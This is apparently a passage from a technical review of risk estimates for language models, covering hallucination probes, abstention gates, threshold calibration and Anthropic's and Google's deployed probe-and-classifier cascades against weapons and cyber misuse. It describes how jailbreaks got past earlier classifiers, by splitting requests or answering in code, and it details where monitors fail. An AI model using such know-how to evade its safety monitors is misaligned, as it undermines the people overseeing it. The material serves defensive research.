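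Training data from the same model is less important. Probes with adapters usually lost just 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC on text written by a different model, which suggests that they partly detect how plausible a statement is, whichever model wrote it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) train small separate models to mark the wrong tokens in a finished solution. On maths problems solved by GPT-4o-mini, their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 64 out of 100 on flawed solutions, up from 10 before training. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times larger, scored 55. However, the small detector raised more false alarms, flagging about 5% of the tokens in flawless solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B.

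A more flexible probe has not clearly improved on the result. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on LongFact answers from Qwen2.5 7B and report an AUROC of 0.95, up from 0.90 for a linear probe. But recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. Their AUROC and accuracy figures match to four decimal places, so at least one is probably a mistake, and the recall is safer to rely on.

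A 10% false positive rate is far too high for a gate on long text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) collected answers to LongFact++ prompts from Gemma 3 12B and found about 42 supported claims in each. If each of those claims had an independent 10% chance of a false flag, a rule that abandons an answer at the first flag would let only about 1% of answers through (0.9⁴² ≈ 0.012), even if everything else in them were true.

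### What the gate gains on short questions

Obeso and colleagues tested that rule on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions whose answers contain few entities. They used adapters with the KL penalty at λ = 0.5. As soon as any token scores above the threshold, the system stops the answer and replaces it with a statement such as "I don't know".

Without the gate, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the gate at a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. The table shows these results as counts per 1,000 questions, along with the points under the abstention rule for three values of the error penalty L.

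| System | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points, L = 0.5 | Points, L = 1 | Points, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 212 | 549 | 239 | −62.5 | −337 | −1,435 |
| Gate at 0.5 | 96 | 95 | 809 | 48.5 | 1 | −189 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gate stops 454 of the 549 wrong answers (83%) and 116 of the 212 right ones (55%), leaving 95 wrong and 96 right. Discarding answers at random until 96 right ones remained would have left about 249 wrong ones, so the score does help distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The gate stops about four wrong answers for each right one. If a right answer earns one point, the gate is therefore better than no gate whenever a wrong answer loses more than about a quarter of a point.

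The gate is still hard to use when errors are serious. Almost half the answers that pass are wrong, so if the penalty for an error is even slightly larger than the reward for a right answer, a system that never answers scores higher. Obeso and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucinations meaningfully requires losing about half the correct answers, which they consider impractical for real use.

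The other four models had the same problem. At a threshold of 0.5, the gate stopped 80% to 87% of their wrong answers and 46% to 71% of their right ones.

| Model | Accuracy on attempted, no gate | Accuracy on attempted, gated | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 48.8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9% | 50.4% | 55% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 18.6% | 37.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.1% | 23.2% | 61% |
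| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5% | 11.3% | 71% |

If the highest token score were a calibrated probability that the answer is wrong, every answer that passed would have at least an even chance of being right. Only for Llama 3.3 70B were at least half of the passing answers right. For Qwen2.5 7B, nearly nine in ten were wrong, so the scores were far too low for questions this hard. Part of the poor result may come from using one fixed threshold for every model, although changing the threshold would not improve how a detector ranks the answers.

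### Repairing the answer instead of withholding it

Withholding a whole answer because of one doubtful date discards everything else in it. A flag can instead trigger a repair, but a repair has to meet a harder condition than abstention. Suppose flagged answers are right 40% of the time and L = 3. Keeping them scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so abstaining gains 1.4. Trying again helps only if the new answer is right more than 40% of the time. If it is right 35% of the time, the average falls to −1.6, which is worse than ignoring the flag.

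Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, found this problem in code generation. When a probe's uncertainty score was too high, their system sampled a new program, up to five times, until the score fell below the threshold. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six set-ups, because the system often replaced a correct first program with a wrong one. The probe was trained to predict disagreement among sampled programs, and its score correlated only modestly with correctness. Retrying until a program passed its tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points. Accuracy was measured with the same tests, so this policy could hardly lower it, but the gain does show that the models could often produce a correct program when a reliable check was used to select it. Rakasi and colleagues suggest using the probe's score, which takes little compute, to decide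 when to run the tests.

Another approach, a form of activation steering, pushes the hidden state away from the direction that the probe associates with errors. Roy and colleagues tried this on seven small models at six strengths, adding the vector at one layer just before the answer began. It corrected none of the wrong answers. Steering at several layers or positions might do better, but it is not obvious how a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones across hundreds of questions could supply the name or date that each question needs.

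Prasad and colleagues got much better results by training the model to make repairs. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and another estimates how likely the claim is to be false. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to maintain, correct or retract the claim. The system inserts any correction or retraction into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

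Before training, Gemma 3 12B tried to correct 48% of the claims that the labelling process had judged false, and only 15% of those corrections worked. Prasad and colleagues improved it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Two further probes supplied much of the reward by estimating whether a correction or retraction had succeeded. These probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not increase its reward by altering its own hidden states. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check every correction and retraction with web search.

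The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The count changed as follows with the trained model and the best of 32 sampled repairs.

| Per answer | Claims |
|---|---|
| False claims the model wrote | 9.6 |
| False claims it then corrected or retracted | −3.1 |
| True claims it wrongly altered | +0.9 |
| Remaining errors | 7.4 |

This is the 58% reduction that Prasad and colleagues report. Most of it comes from the model writing fewer false claims, which they think happens mainly because the repairs already in the text make it more careful in the rest of the answer. Training accounts for only part of the reduction, since the untrained model, with the same probes and inserted repairs, already achieved about 31%. The trained model still made about 59 claims per answer, compared with 64 originally, so the reduction did not come from saying much less.

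The probes caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of their flags were correct. Of the false claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. Retracting a claim amounts to abstaining on it while keeping the rest of the answer. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and judged the final results, so any systematic mistakes it makes would affect both.

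Training also made the model accept flags too readily. Before training, it kept 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged. Afterwards it kept almost none, so only the probe's accuracy protected true claims. In about 3% of answers, the repairs derailed the text. In one, the model corrected a detail of a real Supreme Court case, later wrote that it had never heard of the case, and kept retracting its own statements.

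## How is the threshold set so that the error rate holds?

Obeso and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for all five models in their SimpleQA test, and between 11% and 50% of the answers that passed were correct, depending on the model. A fixed threshold can fail like this even when an estimator ranks answers perfectly. If one estimator's scores are half of another's, both have the same AUROC, but the first needs a threshold half as high to pass the same answers.

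A developer can correct the scores until they behave like probabilities and then calculate the threshold as L/(1 + L). Or the developer can leave the scores alone, count the errors at various thresholds on labelled examples, and choose a threshold with an acceptable error rate.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far an estimator's probabilities are from observed frequencies. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

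ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |c_b − a_b|.

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, c_b is the mean confidence of the answers in that bin, and a_b is the share of them that are right. The table shows 100 invented answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.75 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.75–0.90 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
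| 0.90–1.00 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.07. This average is small, but the largest gap is in the middle bin, where it matters most for a gate with L = 3. All 30 answers in that bin clear the threshold of 0.75, yet they score an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the system should have abstained on them.

Averaging over different tasks can also hide calibration errors. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested models that pick one of several listed options and return a probability for each. After correction, their ECE was between 0.026 and 0.038 on four social-science tasks pooled together, but it reached 0.105 on individual tasks. The pooled ECE was lower because overconfidence on one task cancelled underconfidence on another.

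The usual correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides the numbers that go into the sigmoid or softmax by a positive constant T, the temperature. A probe with a sum of z = 2 outputs 0.88 without scaling and 0.73 with T = 2. A temperature above 1 makes the estimator less confident, and one below 1 more confident. Developers choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on held-out examples. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling often worked better than more complicated corrections, even though it adjusts only one number.

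Dividing every z by the same positive number keeps the z values in the same order, so a probe's AUROC does not change. Temperature scaling therefore cannot help a probe that ranks answers badly. With more than two options, each question's top option also stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. But the ranking of questions by their highest probability can change. For example, one question might have two options with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, and another might have four, with probabilities of 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14. The second question has the higher maximum at T = 1, but at T = 2 the maxima become 0.51 and 0.40.

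For the same reason, a temperature fitted on questions with few options can make calibration worse on questions with many. Kev-9B, one of the open models that Rafe and Das tested, comes with a temperature of 2.3. On CLINC-150, a benchmark of requests to a virtual assistant with 150 possible intents, this temperature raised the model's ECE from 0.051 to 0.377. If the top option has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, a temperature of 2.3 lowers the top probability to 0.54 with five options and to 0.13 with 150. A gate with a threshold of 0.75 would then withhold many correct decisions.

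### Choosing a threshold by counting errors

Counting errors directly requires no assumption that the scores are probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect labelled cases that played no part in training the estimator.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that pass and the wrong ones among them.
3. Convert these counts into an upper bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck.
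4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target, and keep it fixed in use.

For the third step, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). At 95% confidence, this is the highest true error rate that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing as few errors as were observed. If m answers pass the threshold and none is wrong, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), so it takes at least 59 answers without an error to bring the bound below 5%.

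Here is an invented calibration set of 1,000 questions, with a target of 5%.

| Threshold | Answers that pass | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.70 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.60 | 700 | 49 | 7.0% | 8.8% |

The procedure selects 0.80. At 0.70 the observed error rate is also below 5%, but 20 errors in 500 could easily come from a true rate above the target. Setting the threshold by the observed rate alone would let the model answer 10% more of the questions, but with no guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data in this simpler way, and states that it claims no conformal guarantee.

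Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so a search through hundreds of thresholds is likely to find one that passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds. Another solution is to fix the candidates in advance, test them from the strictest to the loosest, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can then be selected only if the first unsafe one passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

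This family of methods, known as Learn-then-Test, limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold. Conformal risk control limits the average error instead, a distinction that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) draws in its survey of earlier work. For a gate, it can limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, with abstentions counting as harmless. With n calibration cases and a target α, it picks the loosest threshold for which

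(wrong answers that pass + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the gate getting the next question wrong. If that question comes from the same population, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so the average over all of them also applies to it.

With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the rule permits 49 wrong answers, which gives a threshold of 0.60. At that threshold, 7% of the answers that pass are wrong. The two methods give different thresholds for the same data and the same "5%" because this rule limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, while the other method limits them as a share of answered questions.

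Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose there are 99 labelled multiple-choice questions and the target is 90%. Each question's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the set includes every option for which 1 minus the model's probability is no larger than the threshold. A gate could answer only when the set contains a single option, but those answers may be right less than 90% of the time, because the 90% is an average over all questions, including the ones with large sets.

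### What the guarantee covers

Let R(t) be the true error rate among answers that pass threshold t. The Learn-then-Test guarantee for the selected threshold is

Pr(R(t) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure, for instance 5%. The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. If many teams each drew their own set from the same population and followed the procedure, at least 95% of them would end up with a threshold that meets the target. A team has no way of knowing whether it is one of the unlucky ones.

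Under conformal risk control, the average error over all those teams is at most α, but a particular team's error can be higher. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that an error rate above α on test data therefore does not by itself contradict the guarantee.

Neither guarantee applies to an individual question or a particular subject. An overall error rate of 5% could combine a 1.25% error rate on history questions, which make up 80% of the traffic, with a 20% error rate on drug dosage questions, which make up the rest. A developer who needs a limit on dosage errors has to calibrate separately on dosage questions.

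Both guarantees also require exchangeable data, which means every ordering of the calibration cases and the new cases is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one unchanging population, but not if the mix of topics changes, the model is updated or an attacker adapts to the gate. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the expected error can then exceed α by as much as the difference between the calibration population and the new one in how often a wrong answer passes. Measuring that difference requires labels from the new population, which would also be enough to recalibrate the threshold.

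Finally, the measured error rate depends on how the labels define an error. Badshah and colleagues compared ways of deciding whether an answer matched the reference. They tested one pair of models on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) with a target error rate of 15%. The gate could accept 56% of cases when a language model compared the meanings, but none when the text had to match exactly, because correct answers in different words then counted as wrong.

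### How much coverage a guarantee costs

Rafe and Das measured this effect on two benchmarks, CLINC-150 and a set of 2,000 decisions from simulated office workflows, such as whether to pay an invoice or how urgent a security incident is. They fixed 50 thresholds in advance and applied Learn-then-Test with the Bonferroni correction to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that at most 5% of accepted decisions would be wrong. The table shows the results for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option without generating text.

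| | CLINC-150 | Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a gate | 91.3% | 73.2% |
| Coverage, threshold tuned on held-out data | 93% | 17% |
| Error rate at that threshold | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Coverage with the guarantee | 52.8% | 8.3% |

The tuned threshold missed the target error rate on the workflows. On CLINC-150, adding the guarantee cut coverage from 93% to 52.8%, and 0.9% of the accepted decisions were wrong, far below the permitted 5%. Much of this strictness comes from testing 50 thresholds on a small dataset. Each test is allowed only a 0.2% chance of wrongly certifying a threshold, so certification takes at least 122 decisions, even if none are wrong.

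Low accuracy explains only part of the poor coverage on the workflows. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), if a model is wrong on a share μ of questions, and μ is above α, any such method must decline at least a share (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. Even a perfect estimator would have to decline 23% of the workflow decisions and 4% of the CLINC-150 ones. The other 69 percentage points lost on the workflows come from imperfect ranking and the margin for luck. The labels probably contribute too, since they are the consensus answers of another model that agrees with itself only 73.5% of the time.

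A threshold cannot guarantee an error rate when the scores hardly vary. Rafe and Das obtained probabilities from Gemma-4-31B, a general language model, in two ways. When they computed them from the likelihood of each option's label, the model got 94% of the CLINC-150 decisions right, but its top option had a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of the decisions. No threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so no decisions could be accepted under the guarantee on either benchmark. When the model instead stated its probabilities in its reply, 50.7% of the CLINC-150 decisions could be accepted under the same guarantee.

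Gathering more evidence can recover some of the lost coverage. Badshah and colleagues applied a risk bound to language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. If the judge is uncertain, the system searches the web and asks it again with the top three results. If the judge is still uncertain, the system abstains. Each stage has its own threshold, and the bound covers the accepted verdicts from both.

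They tested four judges on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They repeatedly split the questions in half at random, using one half to set the thresholds and the other to test them. The next table gives coverage for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers.

| Target error rate | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 63% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
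| Natural Questions | 0% | 2% | 24% | 82% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 4% | 49% | 74% | 96% |

Without the search, coverage at the 20% target would have been 59%, 7% and 5%. The average error rate stayed within the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. This is limited evidence that the guarantee holds, because the guarantee is about how often a single calibration fails, and an average can hide such failures. The proof also covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments search through many pairs. Badshah and colleagues report a more conservative version with a Bonferroni correction for anyone who needs the full guarantee.

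A better estimator raises coverage without weakening the bound. When Badshah and colleagues replaced the judge's output probabilities with a score from an adapter, trained on the judge's hidden states to predict whether its verdict was right, coverage on HotpotQA rose from 4% to 44% at one of the stricter targets. More calibration data also raises coverage. At a 15% target on HotpotQA, the original system covered 25% of questions with 200 calibration cases and 49% with 1,000.

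### Rare harm and false alarms

An error rate of 5% may be acceptable for trivia, but a gate on harm needs a far lower false positive rate because harmful exchanges are rare. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a probe that catches 90% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags are correct, and catching every harmful exchange would add just ten correct flags. This low precision is one reason to use a cascade.

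For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, a developer would need about 33,000 harmless exchanges without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. A threshold set on a few hundred prompts can only support a claim of 1% or 5%.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar text

A claimed error rate of 1% may hold only for the kind of text used in calibration. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a probe threshold set to block 1% of a general collection of instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. Those prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so some increase was to be expected.

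Ordinary users' prompts cause the same problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and measured the rate on real users' harmless prompts. It was 12% to 20% for a linear probe on four chat models, and 12% to 27% for MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's hidden states with those of stored examples. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could have raised the rate to about 9%, but not to 12%.

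Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to around 5% or below. But the linear probe's average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% to 40–71%, because part of its apparent accuracy had come from a threshold that flagged too many real users' prompts.

Small changes in the threshold can have large effects that AUROC does not reflect. On one kind of jailbreak against Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% but all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were bunched just below the first threshold.

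Filters that read only text have the same weakness. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail based on text similarity raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies during calibration. If new replies had been exchangeable with those, each would have had at most a 1 in 193 chance of a false alarm. When the request templates and source formats changed, the guardrail flagged 8% of one model's legitimate replies and 36% of another's.

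A conformal guarantee does not hold under such changes either. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* reports that thresholds moved from one dataset to another missed their target in 14 of 16 cases. In Rafe and Das's benchmark, the threshold that kept Jev's errors near 5% on in-scope requests also let through 31% of out-of-scope requests. Jev's confidence separated the two well (AUROC 0.92), but the threshold had been tuned only for errors on in-scope requests. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option lowered the share of out-of-scope requests let through to 19.5%.

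The error rate can also shift when the text stays the same but the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold, set for a 1% false positive rate, fixed while replacing the language model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures ranking quality, never changed by more than 0.006, so a routine check of it would have missed the problem.

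Shire and Kim repaired the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from the prompts' scores, which required no new labels. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The repair restores only the false positive rate. To find out whether the probe still catches as many harmful prompts, a developer also has to run labelled harmful examples through the new model.

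## How do deployed systems use risk estimates to stop harmful exchanges?

Anthropic and Google both run probes on live traffic to catch people who try to misuse their models. Harmful requests are so rare that most of a probe's flags are false alarms. Both companies have therefore developed cascades, in which the probe scores every exchange and a slower, more accurate classifier checks the ones that look suspicious or doubtful.

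### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that gets a model to answer most of the harmful questions in a field.

An earlier version used two language models, one to check the prompt and one to check the answer. Attackers got past it by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in coded language that only made sense alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, so they turned to probes to reduce the compute required.

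Their probe joins the hidden states from all of Claude's layers into one long vector ψ for each token t, and computes

z_t = W · ψ_t + b.

The sigmoid of z_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks in a test set succeeded. More succeeded when it read fewer layers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the all-layer probe needs 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

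The system can stop an answer at any token, so one stray high score could block a harmless exchange. To prevent this, training uses the average of z over the last 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have z = −2 and one has z = 8. The token with z = 8 would, on its own, give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average is −1.4, which gives 20%. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. When deployed, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running value, so it stores only one number.

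### Letting the beginning count as harmless

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations may begin with the same innocent chemistry question, but only the first turns to weapons. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for a low score on the shared beginning in the first conversation and for a high score in the second. If both kinds of conversation were equally common, the probe would minimise this loss by assigning a 50% probability of harm throughout the beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

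Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe's score is high:

loss = Σ w_t CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ).

Here z̄_t is the smoothed score, y is the label of the exchange, CE is the cross-entropy, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores.

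Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 positions, and the probe gives −4 to the first 90 and +4 to the last 10. Weighting all positions equally gives a loss of 3.6, nearly all of it from the first 90 positions. With the new weights the loss is 0.03, because those 90 positions together get only 0.3% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the beginning as harmless and still fit the exchange's harmful label.

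In a harmless exchange, the same weights increase the loss from a false alarm. If one position scores +4 and the other 99 score −4, that position gets 97% of the weight and the loss is 3.9, compared with 0.06 under equal weights. This weighting suits a system that stops the answer at the first flag.

Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and combining them worked best. They also did better than a loss that gradually shifts from individual tokens to the highest score, a schedule similar to the one Obeso and colleagues used for invented entities.

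### From the probe to a decision

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two separate exchange classifiers on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks by people whose attempts were not used in training. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which they made from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

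Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's score let through far fewer attacks than using either score alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, although the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe and the Haiku classifier having less overlap in their errors. They base this on rank correlation, a measure of how similarly two scores order the same attempts, which was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two separate classifiers. A noisier score would also lower the correlation, so the gain from averaging is better evidence that the probe adds new information. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test set, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights were close to the best.

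The final system works in three steps:

1. The probe scores the exchange as Claude writes the answer.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. If it rises above the threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 combine to −0.15, so a strongly negative classifier score can offset a false alarm from the probe. The classifier cannot catch an attack that the probe scores below the first threshold, because that exchange never reaches the classifier. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly all attacks, even if it sends many harmless exchanges to the second stage.

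### Cost, refusals and attacks

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic in a "shadow" deployment, which scores live exchanges without interfering with them. The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. The table compares this system with the three they built before it.

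| System | Compute (first system = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system refused 0.05% of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, so it would wrongly refuse at most that share. Its refusal rate is much lower than the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its original system in 2025. But the two systems in the middle of the table refused even fewer exchanges, so the probe's main benefit is that it saves compute.

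That saving is about 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier. Moving to two classifiers, along with newer models and software improvements, cut compute by a factor of 5.4, and the probe cut it by a further factor of 8. In the two-classifier system, the smaller classifier read every exchange and needed a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, which read about 10% of the traffic. If the larger one uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges, the average falls to 0.055 units, or about one-eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the total adds about 1% to the compute for running Claude.

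To measure security, Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 for a successful attack. Each attack targeted a set of eight questions, and counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. In about 1,700 hours, testers found one such attack on the final system, after 30 hours of work. None found an attack that got the model to answer all eight.

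These counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. If testers had found high-risk attacks at the same rate as they did against the first system, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The rewards, some of the questions and the protected model also changed between campaigns. Testers in the paid programme had found no complete universal jailbreak for the third system either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

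Automated attacks have since become much stronger. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated tester took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat the best human submission on each of eight questions, against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers.

A gate also protects only the exchanges it checks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

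### The same design in later Claude models

Anthropic has since extended the design to cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model in July, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a trained language model that joins the probe in making the final decision. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of misuse and on attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself.

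Deciding what to block is hard in this field because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for weaknesses, which developers need to do to fix their own programs. The gate blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers lack the source code more often than defenders do. Defenders whom Anthropic has verified can apply for exemptions, so the probe's estimate can lead to different actions depending on who is asking.

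Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, describes a milder action than refusal. On most interfaces, when the gate flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Under the blocking rule in the first section, the best threshold was about 1% when a missed attack was 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If an answer from a weaker model makes a false alarm a tenth as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1%.

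Anthropic chose a stricter setting for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and accepts that the gate will stop some harmless work. The gate intervenes more often than the one on Opus 5, but less often than the one on Fable 5 did at launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the launch version intervened on something like 5% of a typical reader's queries. His rough estimate also covers biology and AI research, but it is a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for weapons alone. A low refusal rate in one probe-based system is weak evidence of the rate in another, because the topic and threshold may differ.

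The gate fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of cyber skill, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. However, these tests were not designed to hide their purpose, and Anthropic says jailbreaking the gate is extremely difficult but not impossible.

### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

Google's probes also target cyberattacks, but they score the user's input rather than the model's answer. Kramár and colleagues trained them on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini products. The published error rates come from test sets rather than live traffic.

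The main difficulty was length. Some prompts contain whole code repositories, and an attacker can put one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The probe has a score for every token and must pool them into a single score for the prompt. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways of doing this:

- **Mean pooling** averages the token scores, so every token counts equally.
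- **Attention pooling** gives token j a learned weight proportional to exp(q · y_j), where y_j is its hidden state after a small neural network, and takes the weighted average of the scores v · y_j. Several "heads", each with its own q and v, do this in parallel, and the probe adds their results.
- **Maximum pooling** has each head take its highest token score, max(v · y_j), and adds these maxima.
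- **Rolling-window pooling** computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest one.

The table gives the pooled score at three prompt lengths for an invented example. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 8, every other token scores −1, and attention gives each harmful token about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of a harmless one. A pooled score above zero means the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%.

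| Pooling | 200 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 7.9 | 4.4 | −0.9 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

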